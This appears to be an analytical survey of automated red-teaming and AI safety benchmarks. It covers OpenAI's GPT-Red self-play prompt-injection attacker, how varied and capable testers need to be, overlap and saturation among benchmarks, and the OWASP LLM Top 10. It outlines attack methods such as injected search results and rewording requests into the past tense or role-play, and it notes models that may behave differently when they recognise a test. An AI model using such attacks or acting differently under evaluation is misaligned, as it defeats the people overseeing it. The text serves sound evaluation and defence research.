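GPT-Red is the largest published attempt to make an automated tester keep finding new attacks. OpenAI trained it with roughly as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent main models. The training mostly covered prompt injection, both the indirect kind described earlier and a direct kind, in which the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions.

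The method is called self-play because the attacker and the defenders improve by competing. In each round, a program picks a task, a defender model, a harmful goal and one place where the attacker may insert text, such as a search result. The attacker tries drafts on the defender and submits its best one. If the text breaks the rules of the exercise, the attacker gets no reward. Otherwise the defender continues its task with the text in place. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and still finishes its task. Both models then learn from the result.

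Self-play deals with repetition by making old attacks stop working. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more complex ones only later. An observer who stopped at a low point would have thought there were no new attacks left to find.

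Training against many defenders also helped. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then tested whether attacks that worked on one model also worked on the other eight. Many did not, so the attacker had found different weaknesses in different models. This is better evidence of variety than differences in wording, because it depends on how the targets behaved. For the final version, however, the researchers judged the attacks diverse by their own inspection, and their main results are success rates, not counts of distinct failures.

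Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, with GPT-5.1 as the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it could not try out its attacks, and much better when it could. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans did. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The organisers had already fixed the scenarios and goals, so the comparison showed that GPT-Red was better at reaching given goals but did not test whether it could think of new ones.

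A smaller test provides the most useful evidence about saturation. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked the same coding agent in ten data-theft tasks, with three runs per tester. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to succeed on harder ones. If OpenAI had used only GPT-5.5, the lack of further progress would have suggested that the agent had few weaknesses left, even though a better tester could still find more.

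Results against older and newer targets are harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT-5 models that GPT-Red had not trained against. The attacks worked much more often on the earlier models, in some cases nearly twice as often. Against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained to resist GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts in the contest scenarios. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack in the contest dataset, including one that was wrongly graded as successful until a person corrected the error.

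GPT-5.6 evidently still had weaknesses that the old human attacks no longer revealed. OpenAI had kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks and several whole types of task out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every one of these held-out sets, but no more than 89% in any of them. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors.

Wallace and colleagues also report one duplicate finding. GPT-Red discovered a powerful family of attacks that worked on a wide range of models, and the researchers considered it new at the time. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently found the same family and described it in *Prompt injection as role confusion* (2026). One case is not enough to estimate how often such duplicates occur.

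### A hundred runs of one model

Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD suggest that using one model repeatedly can provide some of the variety of using several models.

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, the independent researcher Galip Erdem (2026) measured how much repeated runs vary. He gave four models 100 attempts each, of up to 25 turns, at breaking into a server he had set up with three known weaknesses. He recorded how often each model exploited all three and how many different routes it took, where a route is the order in which it went through the stages of the attack.

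| Model | Runs that exploited all three | Different routes in 100 runs | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 | 12 |

The most reliable model repeated itself fairly often, while GPT-4o-mini almost never took the same route twice. Part of GPT-4o-mini's variety is probably due to its longer runs, which have more chances to diverge. Claude's figures aren't comparable with the others, because Erdem accidentally ran it with a setting that makes answers more random, and an outage at its provider cut short 39 of its runs.

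The routes, however varied, all led to the same three weaknesses. Counting each route as a separate finding would make GPT-4o-mini's 98 routes look like the result of a very productive search.

By the discovery formula, two Gemini runs would find 2.96 of the three weaknesses on average if runs are independent, and so would one run each of Gemini and GPT-4o-mini. Two Qwen runs would find 2.31, and replacing one of them with a Gemini run would raise this to 2.88. So on this server, mixing models helped only when it replaced a weak tester with a strong one. The server had few weaknesses, all easy to find, so using different models could add little.

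The models' other behaviour differed more. Qwen used login details from one service to try to enter another in 57% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49%, but Gemini and Claude never did. If a failure depended on that step, a hundred Gemini runs would have missed it, and another hundred probably would have too, while two or three Qwen runs would have been enough to find it. The difference may not come from the models themselves, because Qwen could see the whole history of its run, whereas the others saw only the latest exchanges, and GPT-4o-mini's runs were longer.

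Erdem did the runs in March 2026 with models from 2024 and 2025, two of them small, inexpensive versions. Newer models are much more capable, so the success rates are out of date. The difference between a reliable tester and a varied one could remain in newer models, but these data can't show whether it does.

### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Research on how language models answer questions gives reasons to doubt that testers built on three companies' models would run fairly independent searches.

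*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

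Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others, so two strangers would also agree more than a third of the time. Comparing pairs of models is more informative, since all of them faced the same questions. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, uses a different measure of similarity and, according to Kim and colleagues, also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

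How much an organiser gains by using models from different companies depends on the models. On the leaderboard with 71 models, sharing a developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, less than half the effect of a typical difference in one model's accuracy. On the leaderboard with 349 openly available models, sharing a developer and sharing an architecture were each associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and accuracy mattered less.

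A third comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), reports an even higher figure, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This figure needs more caution, because part of the correlation comes from the events rather than from habits the models share. Each error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two excellent forecasters both gave every event a 70% chance, their errors would correlate perfectly, because neither could know the outcome.

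None of these studies involved red-teaming, and models that choose the same wrong answer in an exam might still write very different tests. Shared errors probably do more harm in judging answers than in writing tests. Suppose the bank's chatbot, the tester and the judge all rely on the same outdated limit for deposit insurance. The tester has no reason to test it, and if the subject comes up anyway, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. The failure is never logged, and adding another model with the same outdated information would not help.

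Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The overrating was especially noticeable when both models came from the same company.

In the CART study, six models reviewed 282 verdicts by a seventh and agreed with 98.9% of them. Their agreement makes careless errors unlikely, but it would not reveal a mistake that all seven shared. Zhang and colleagues recognise this and recommend checking a sample against human labels. For the bank, one employee who knows the current insurance limit would be more useful than a seventh AI reviewer.

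### When the target is more capable than the tester

Automated testers face another limit when developers keep using an older model to test a stronger new one. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 600 pairs of tester and target models. The study used four existing attack methods and 50 kinds of harmful request from a public benchmark. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked. General capability was measured by score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

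Testers' success rate rose almost linearly with their capability. Success declined gradually as a target's score approached the strongest tester's, then fell rapidly once the target's score was higher. The gap between tester and target mattered more than the tester's own level.

A large capability gap between the target and its testers can produce a flat discovery curve even if the target has as many failures as before. If ten independent testers each have a 20% chance of finding a particular failure, at least one will find it 89% of the time. If the developer switches to a more capable model and each tester's chance drops to 0.2%, that figure falls to 2%. The testers' reports would be nearly empty, and adding ten more of the same kind would make little difference. A stronger tester, including one that an attacker might have, could still find the failure.

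Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human red-teaming will become steadily less effective. They treat a human as a tester with a fixed exam score of 89.8% and extend the curve to future models. This prediction is much more speculative, because an exam score is only a rough measure of red-teaming skill. Testers' success was more closely related to scores on the social science parts of the exam than to scores on the science and mathematics parts. People also learn and use tools, so their ability isn't fixed.

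Training can greatly improve attacking skill without a new generation of models. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, and after training it clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 as an attacker. Safety training can also raise a target's resistance independently of its general ability. Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to attack than their exam scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training.

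The study measured success on the same 50 requests throughout, so it can't show how many distinct failures a strong tester finds that a weak one misses. But it gives developers a reason to run two checks before accepting a report of no failures. The same testers should attack an older model with known failures, and a stronger tester should also test the new model. If the original testers find the known failures and the stronger tester finds nothing in the new model, lack of skill is a less likely explanation for why they found nothing.

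## How much do safety benchmarks overlap, and do they wear out?

A developer who runs the same benchmark on each new model may eventually learn very little from it. A second benchmark helps only if it tests something different, and two benchmarks with different names can test much the same thing.

### Four kinds of overlap

Suppose the bank has two benchmarks for comparing chatbots. They could overlap in any of these ways:

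| Overlap | Example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identical prompts | Both ask for the same customer's address in the same words | Count of matching texts |
| Similar wording | The two requests differ only in the customer's name | Similarity of the texts |
| Same category of harm | One asks for an address, the other for a telephone number in the middle of a long story | Labels, or automatic grouping by meaning |
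| Similar rankings | One tests privacy and the other invented fees, but the same chatbots do well on both | Correlation between the rankings |

Which kind of overlap matters depends on what the bank wants to know. In the last row, the bank could skip the second benchmark if it only wants to pick the best chatbot, because both benchmarks would lead to the same choice. If it wants to find failures, it should run both, since a privacy test won't show whether a chatbot invents fees.

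Identical prompts are the easiest to detect. A program ignores differences in spacing and capitalization and counts the matches. But this misses prompts that differ by even one word, so the main comparisons of safety benchmarks have measured similarity instead.

### AdvBench, HarmBench and ordinary conversation

AdvBench and HarmBench are widely used collections of harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared them with each other and with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations.

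Kaur measured similarity in two ways. The first counts the words that two texts share and gives rare words more weight. The second uses a neural network to map texts by meaning, similar to the STAR study's map of red-team conversations. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. Their similarity to the real queries was 0.057 and 0.055, less than a third as high.

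Kaur also calculated distances between whole collections. AdvBench and HarmBench were 0.014 to 0.022 apart, depending on the measure, and 0.014 to 0.020 from the real queries. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant region of possible attacks.

Each benchmark looks narrow from the similarity figures, but the distances don't support calling the two redundant. If they covered much the same material, they should be closer to each other than to ordinary conversation, but each is about equally far from both.

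It's also hard to tell whether 0.014 is a large distance. Splitting AdvBench randomly in half and measuring the distance between the halves would give a baseline. If the halves were 0.001 apart, AdvBench and HarmBench would clearly be different collections, but if they were 0.013 apart, none of the distances would mean much.

A benchmark that differs from ordinary use isn't necessarily flawed, because attackers don't write like ordinary users. Kaur acknowledges that the real queries cover only everyday conversations and that a benchmark far from them could still be close to real attacks. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

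### The same harms, unevenly covered

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, compared five open safety datasets: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and one from the company GretelAI. They converted the prompts into points as in Kaur's second method, flattened the points into a two-dimensional map and used a program to divide the map into clusters.

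They chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which compares a prompt's average distance to the others in its own cluster (a) with its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster (b). The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. It is close to 1 for a prompt deep inside a well-separated cluster and close to 0 for one on a border. The highest average score was about 0.47, which roughly means that prompts were half as far from the others in their own cluster as from those in the nearest other cluster.

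By this measure, six clusters fit best, although a second method suggested five. Their labels included hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. The five datasets covered these subjects unevenly. GretelAI's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm, so a developer who used only one of them would barely test some harms.

The datasets may differ partly in style. In GretelAI and WildGuardMix, the median prompt has over 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three. These two datasets also stand out in subject, so the program may have grouped some prompts by length as well as by meaning. Bennion and colleagues also accepted a confidence level of 85% instead of the usual 95% to include smaller datasets.

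This method also could not reveal a harm missing from all five datasets. GPT-4 labelled the clusters from a few sample prompts, using the categories of AEGIS 2.0. It could choose "Other" but never did. The six categories are therefore a coarse description of what these datasets contain, and a seventh kind of failure could easily exist outside them.

Two benchmarks can also share a label without testing the same thing. Yu and colleagues cite work by Ghosh and colleagues in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into separate groups, such as prompts about planning an act and prompts about playing a role in a story. Some harmless prompts landed near the harmful ones and drew harmful answers. If one benchmark contained only the planning prompts and another only the role-play prompts, comparing their labels would still show complete overlap.

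Yu and colleagues surveyed coverage more broadly, sorting 210 benchmarks by how well people understood each risk and whether anyone was watching for it.

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, using triggers set in advance | 170 |
| New examples of risks that people expect but don't fully understand | 33 |
| Problems documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
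| Risks that nobody foresaw | 2 |

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as indications of a trend, but 170 to 2 is still a large imbalance. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 use fixed data and 143 test only a single exchange. All 143 would miss a failure that appears only after an hour of conversation, however different their prompts are. Only 72 state which risks they leave out, so a developer combining several benchmarks often can't tell whether they all leave out the same risk.

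### Do they rank models in the same order?

Researchers usually measure agreement between rankings with Spearman's correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose one benchmark ranks five chatbots 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same chatbots 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four chatbots each move one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones average 0.

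In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a shared label, such as "bias" or "refusal", and checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly.

Agreement between safety benchmarks was often weak. A model that ranks high on one bias test may therefore rank low on another, so a developer can't assume the second test is redundant. Desai and colleagues point out that the reason is uncertain. One of the tests may be bad, or both may be good tests of different things people call "bias".

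They also found that benchmarks sometimes agreed because of their format. Two tests with the same kind of task or scoring could rank models more similarly than two tests of the same subject did. If the bank's privacy test and its fees test both use multiple-choice questions, the rankings may agree just because some chatbots are better at multiple choice.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found strong overlap among tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. They evaluated 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. Models' estimated abilities on two refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89, so running both adds little for ranking models.

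Both benchmarks also correlated strongly and negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. So models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. HarmBench does not penalize this, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on it.

The researchers looked for the smallest number of underlying abilities that could account for the results. A single ability explained 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, and three, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. HarmBench falls under refusal strictness and AdvBench under contextual harm. Those two abilities have a correlation of 0.65, so the two benchmarks seem to overlap partly in how they rank models, even though Kaur's distances give no sign that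 their prompts overlap.

I'm not sure that AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the two benchmarks in the third group, have much in common besides their scoring. They are the only two of the eight that a program scored by searching the answers for set phrases. Given what Desai and colleagues found about format, the third ability may partly reflect how models word their refusals.

Tests of AI agents seem to overlap less. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.22 between several agent-safety benchmarks, too low for the researchers to infer a common safety ability. But the study compared only 18 models, so a correlation of 0.22 for a single pair of benchmarks is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6.

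Individual benchmarks also contain a lot of repetition. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate a model's score on several benchmarks from about ten prompts, using a program that chose each prompt based on the earlier answers. This cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The other prompts aren't necessarily duplicates in the sense used for red teams. Ten prompts can be enough to predict that a chatbot will fail 5% of a test without showing which 5%, so a developer who wants to repair the failures has to run the rest.

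### Does a safety score just track capability?

More capable models might do better on safety benchmarks simply because they understand the questions better. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes a way to check this. Researchers collect many models' scores on several capability benchmarks, such as exams and mathematics problems. They combine these into one capability score per model, using a weighted sum that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. They then calculate Spearman's correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on a safety benchmark. A value close to 1 suggests that the safety benchmark mostly measures capability.

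According to Desai and colleagues, the study found high correlations for many safety benchmarks. Their own results include BBQ, a well-known test of social bias made up of questions about short scenes involving members of different groups. When they scored BBQ by accuracy, its ranking of models was closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. They add that companies often report this score as their only measure of bias for new commercial models. A company could therefore appear to have reduced bias just by releasing a model with better reading comprehension.

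Later results show that this doesn't hold for every safety test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and among the most inclined to take dangerous actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also a strong model, was much less inclined. An exploratory analysis in *Safety, or Just Capability?* even placed safety on one agent test, AgentHarm, at the opposite end of a scale from scores on two difficult exams.

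These findings don't refute *Safetywashing*, because the later studies used different models and different measures of capability. The link between capability and safety scores probably depends on what a model has to do to pass. Capability helps when the model must choose the right answer, as in BBQ, but may not help when it must decline to do something harmful. In that case, a weak model may look safe because it can't carry out the harmful task.

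Scores on a safety benchmark that mostly measures capability will approach the maximum as models improve, even if nobody works on safety. If the benchmark is meant to measure bias, a developer would be mistaken to read the high scores as progress on bias, because its old failures would have disappeared from the log mostly because models became more capable.

### Measuring when a benchmark stops telling models apart

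A prompt distinguishes between two models only if they respond differently. Item response theory, the method that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues borrowed from educational testing, makes this precise. If a model passes a prompt with probability P, the information that the prompt gives about the model's ability is

a² × P × (1 − P)

where a measures how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a prompt that a model passes half the time gives 0.25 units, while one that it passes 99% of the time gives about 0.01. It would take about 250 such easy prompts to provide as much information as ten well-matched ones. As models improve, more and more prompts become easy, so a benchmark can lose most of its information while keeping all its prompts.

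Akhtar and colleagues use a simpler index that needs only the published scores. It compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the size of the gap that chance alone could produce. For a benchmark with 1,000 items, a top score of 0.95 and a fifth score of 0.93, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Replace the number of items with its square root, which gives 31.6.
2. Calculate the standard error of the gap: √[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 31.6] ≈ 0.060.
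3. Divide the gap by this error: 0.02 / 0.060 ≈ 0.34.
4. Calculate the index: exp(−0.34²) ≈ 0.89.

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high saturation and values above 0.9 very high, so this benchmark is highly saturated.

The square root in the first step has a large effect. The usual formula for a standard error would use all 1,000 items. Using a lower number is partly justified, because similar items carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would carry as much information as the actual items. But Akhtar and colleagues did not estimate it from how similar the items are. They took the square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results.

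| Items | Index with the square root | Index with the full number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The two scores are 0.95 and 0.93 in every row. If the index uses the full number of items instead of its square root, a benchmark with 1,000 items falls from "high" to "low" saturation. Akhtar and colleagues tested this alternative on their own data, and only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The benchmarks' ranking changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92. So the index is reasonable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but a count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on the use of the square root.

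The bands also fit poorly with the paper's definition of saturation. The paper treats two scores as statistically alike if they differ by less than 1.96 standard errors, a cutoff that corresponds to an index of about 0.02. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the gap was only 1.23 standard errors. The two scores therefore count as alike, yet the benchmark's index of 0.22 puts it in the "low saturation" band. If we calculate the standard error from all 2,500 questions, the same gap is almost nine standard errors.

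### What happened to 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, chosen mostly because developers often reported them or researchers often cited them. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the top band. In a regression on many benchmark properties, age and number of items predicted saturation most consistently. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and those with more items were less saturated.

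Neither keeping the test questions private nor asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made a detectable difference to how long benchmarks lasted. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of similar age, though the researchers could not fully rule out other differences between the benchmarks as the reason.

The finding about size follows partly from how the index is calculated. As the table above shows, adding items lowers the index even if the models' scores stay the same, so anyone could have predicted the direction of the effect from the formula alone. The advice to build larger benchmarks is still sound, because they can detect smaller differences.

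The effect of age is less certain than the regression might suggest. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, and the trend on its own was not statistically significant. Selection may have hidden part of the trend, because developers often stop reporting a saturated benchmark, and one that hardly anyone reported between 2022 and 2025 was less likely to enter the sample.

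Age could also matter for two reasons. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers repeatedly optimise their models for familiar tests. Another possible reason is that people who wrote a benchmark in 2018 only had to make it difficult for that year's models, so old tests would saturate sooner even if no developer had ever looked at them. The researchers say that their analysis can't identify the cause.

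The result about private tests is the weakest because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Failing to find a difference in such a small group doesn't justify publishing the test questions.

Most of the 60 benchmarks test capability. Only two are clearly about safety: AIR-Bench, which covers risks named in regulations and company policies, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA had a moderate index of 0.55. So Akhtar and colleagues provide good evidence that benchmarks in general often stop distinguishing between the best models, but very little evidence about how quickly safety benchmarks do.

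### Fixed, learned or too blunt

Suppose the bank has a benchmark of 500 requests for other customers' data. Its old chatbot complied with 60 of them, and three new candidates each comply with two or three. The developers may have fixed the behaviour, the new chatbots may have learned to refuse these particular requests, or the benchmark may be too small to show which candidate is safest. More than one of these can be true.

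The bank can test whether a candidate has learned the original wording by rewriting the 500 requests. If a candidate that failed 3 of the originals fails 50 of the new versions, it probably has. But the new versions might just be harder, so the bank should also give both sets to a chatbot released before the original test was published. If that chatbot fails about 60 requests in each set, the sets are about equally difficult, and learning is the best explanation for the candidate's result.

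Models encounter test questions in training. Akhtar and colleagues cite two studies of this. Balloccu and colleagues (2024) estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples, and Deng and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude could fill in missing parts of real test questions unusually well. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, also covers the effects of this contamination.

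The danger is a little different for safety tests. The more likely problem is that a developer trains the model to refuse the public requests, or very similar ones. Just reading a harmful request on a website doesn't teach a model to refuse it, because the request doesn't come with the correct answer, as an exam question might.

There is evidence that models sometimes comply with a reworded version of a request they would otherwise refuse. Kaur lists published attacks that put requests into the past tense, another language, a code or a role-play, and treats their success as a sign that models learn to refuse certain formulations rather than the underlying harm. But Kaur did not measure how often such attacks succeed. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, so we can't use the list to estimate what share of rewordings would succeed.

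Tests on real users' queries suggest the same thing. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ToxicChat, a benchmark built from real questions to chatbots. Models trained on existing collections of harmful content did poorly on it. The paper also describes LifeTox, a dataset whose creators found that existing safety datasets relied mainly on red-team prompts and often contained predictable, repetitive scenarios. Both projects are about detecting harmful text, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots that refuse requests.

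The stronger evidence comes from the automated red teams in the previous section, which still found failures in Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.6 when older tests found few or none. Even that doesn't prove the models had learned the older tests.

Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions should prevent models from learning them, so refreshed benchmarks help separate learning from the other explanations. LiveBench, which adds new questions to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99, or 0.70 if we use the full number of items instead of its square root. The leading models were therefore hard to tell apart even on fairly fresh questions, although the top scores, at about 79%, were not close to perfect. LiveCodeBench, a refreshed programming test, had an index of 0.77, but this drops to almost zero with the full number of items. Fresh questions don't guarantee that a test will keep separating models,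 though the LiveCodeBench evidence for this depends entirely on using the square root.

A test can also fail to distinguish between models whose scores look very different. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found average safety scores ranging from 52.4% to 86.2%, but no significant difference between any two models after correcting for the 190 possible comparisons. This may be partly due to the analysis. The ten subject areas varied greatly in difficulty, and even the best models did badly on privacy and impersonation. Comparing each pair of models area by area would have cancelled out this shared difficulty and might have revealed some differences.

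Small differences are even harder to detect when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that the 520 prompts of AdvBench would detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% only about 23% of the time. The bank's 500 requests would do no better, so a result of two failures against three gives it no basis for choosing which candidate to buy. It needs many more requests, or harder ones that the candidates fail more often.

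Scores on some tests level off because the grading is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues note that OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, partly because many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions. A better model could raise its score on those tasks only by guessing what the faulty checks would accept.

Before accepting that the developers have fixed the behaviour, the bank should also ask the candidate chatbots for information they are supposed to give, such as a customer's own balance. The negative correlation between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard suggests that a good score on harmful requests can come partly from refusing too much. A chatbot that refuses to discuss accounts would pass the privacy test but fail to help customers with their own accounts.

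A model might recognise the test and behave more cautiously than usual. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for this by checking for implausible patterns of passes. For example, a model that fails easy prompts but passes hard ones may not be behaving normally. To test this check, they instructed models to be extra cautious either on one category of harm or when a certain phrase appeared. The check caught at least 80% of these cases and wrongly flagged 10% of normal models. A model that is equally cautious on every prompt still produces a plausible pattern, and the only way they found to catch it was to compare its results with the same model's earlier ones.

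## Do public lists of failures send every tester to the same places?

Two safety benchmarks may cover the same categories because their designers both took them from a public list of failures. Red teams also use such lists to plan their tests and label what they find. If a kind of failure is missing from the lists, many teams may overlook it, and their reports of no new findings will seem to confirm one another.

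### What the main lists cover

OWASP first published its Top 10 for applications built on language models in 2023. Hundreds of security experts contributed to the latest edition (OWASP, 2026). The table shows five of the ten classes and how their ranks changed, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a comparison by the security company Invicti.

| Class | What goes wrong | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
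|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires, and does damage with them | 6 | 3 |
| Unbounded consumption | Users can run up huge computing costs or overload the service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | A convincing wrong answer leads to a bad decision or action | 9 | 7 |
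| Hidden context exposure | The model reveals instructions or other material that users should not see | 7 | 8 |

OWASP kept all ten classes from 2025 in its 2026 edition and added no wholly new one. It widened several classes and renamed one. "System prompt leakage", which covered only the developer's instructions to the model, became "hidden context exposure", which also covers documents that the application looks up for the model and descriptions of the model's tools.

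Stable headings in a top-ten list are weak evidence about the failures they cover. The headings may be stable because testers have stopped finding new classes of failure, but the list also has only ten places, and a broad class can include a new kind of failure without a new entry.

Other public lists divide the subject differently. MITRE ATLAS lists the methods attackers use against AI systems. MLCommons, an industry consortium, sorts the prompts in its AILuminate benchmark by the harm an answer could do, using categories such as hate and privacy. The MIT AI Risk Repository gathers risks from dozens of earlier frameworks. Some of these are effects on society, such as job losses, that no red team could find by questioning a chatbot.

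A failure can fit one list and not another. In the bank's log, the leaked addresses and balances belong under OWASP's "sensitive information disclosure", and the invented fee under "misinformation". The discouraged loan application and the worse terms for older customers have no obvious place, because none of the ten headings is about discrimination. A list of harms to people would probably include both but leave out a customer who runs up the bank's computing bill.

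The 2026 edition includes an appendix that matches its ten classes to nine other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS and CWE. This helps teams that use different lists compare their reports. It also means two teams with different lists may be testing for many of the same failures.

### An expert vote and 6,639 incidents

Earlier editions of the OWASP list relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents. ReversingLabs, another security company, says the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automatic classifiers then sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail.

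The vote still counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. If each source gives every class a score between 0 and 1, a class that tops the vote but never appears in the incidents scores 0.75, while one that tops the incidents but gets no votes scores 0.25. OWASP's exact formula may differ, but with these weights a class that practitioners have hardly noticed is unlikely to rank high, however much damage it does.

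Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident records, the largest disagreement between the two sources. Misinformation moved up only two places. If red teams share the practitioners' opinion, they will spend little time on misinformation and find little of it. The STAR comparison is consistent with this concern, since users often flagged conversations about advice, which red teams had barely covered.

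Prompt injection, by contrast, would not have made OWASP's top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP attributes this to teams defending against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach a public database.

That is plausible, but the incident count would also be low if attackers seldom tried prompt injection or if victims didn't recognise it. Testing provides better evidence. Contest participants and GPT-Red both succeeded with prompt injection against many models, so the weakness clearly exists even if few people have reported incidents.

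### From a list to a test

A list shapes testing most directly through the test plan. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, an encyclopedia entry for programmers, notes that security teams use the OWASP list as a checklist of what their red-teaming should cover. The keyword lists that some Chinese companies gave their testers were narrower checklists.

Testing software can have the public lists built in. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes agents that choose attacks from a catalogue, run them, judge the results and label each finding with categories from public lists. In one demonstration, a single operator used such an agent from the security firm Dreadnode to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The attacks covered 68 goals, and 85% of the attacks succeeded.

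That is about 570 successes, or eight for each goal. The operator gets hundreds of labelled findings, but grouped by goal, they amount to at most 68 distinct failures, all in areas that somebody chose beforehand.

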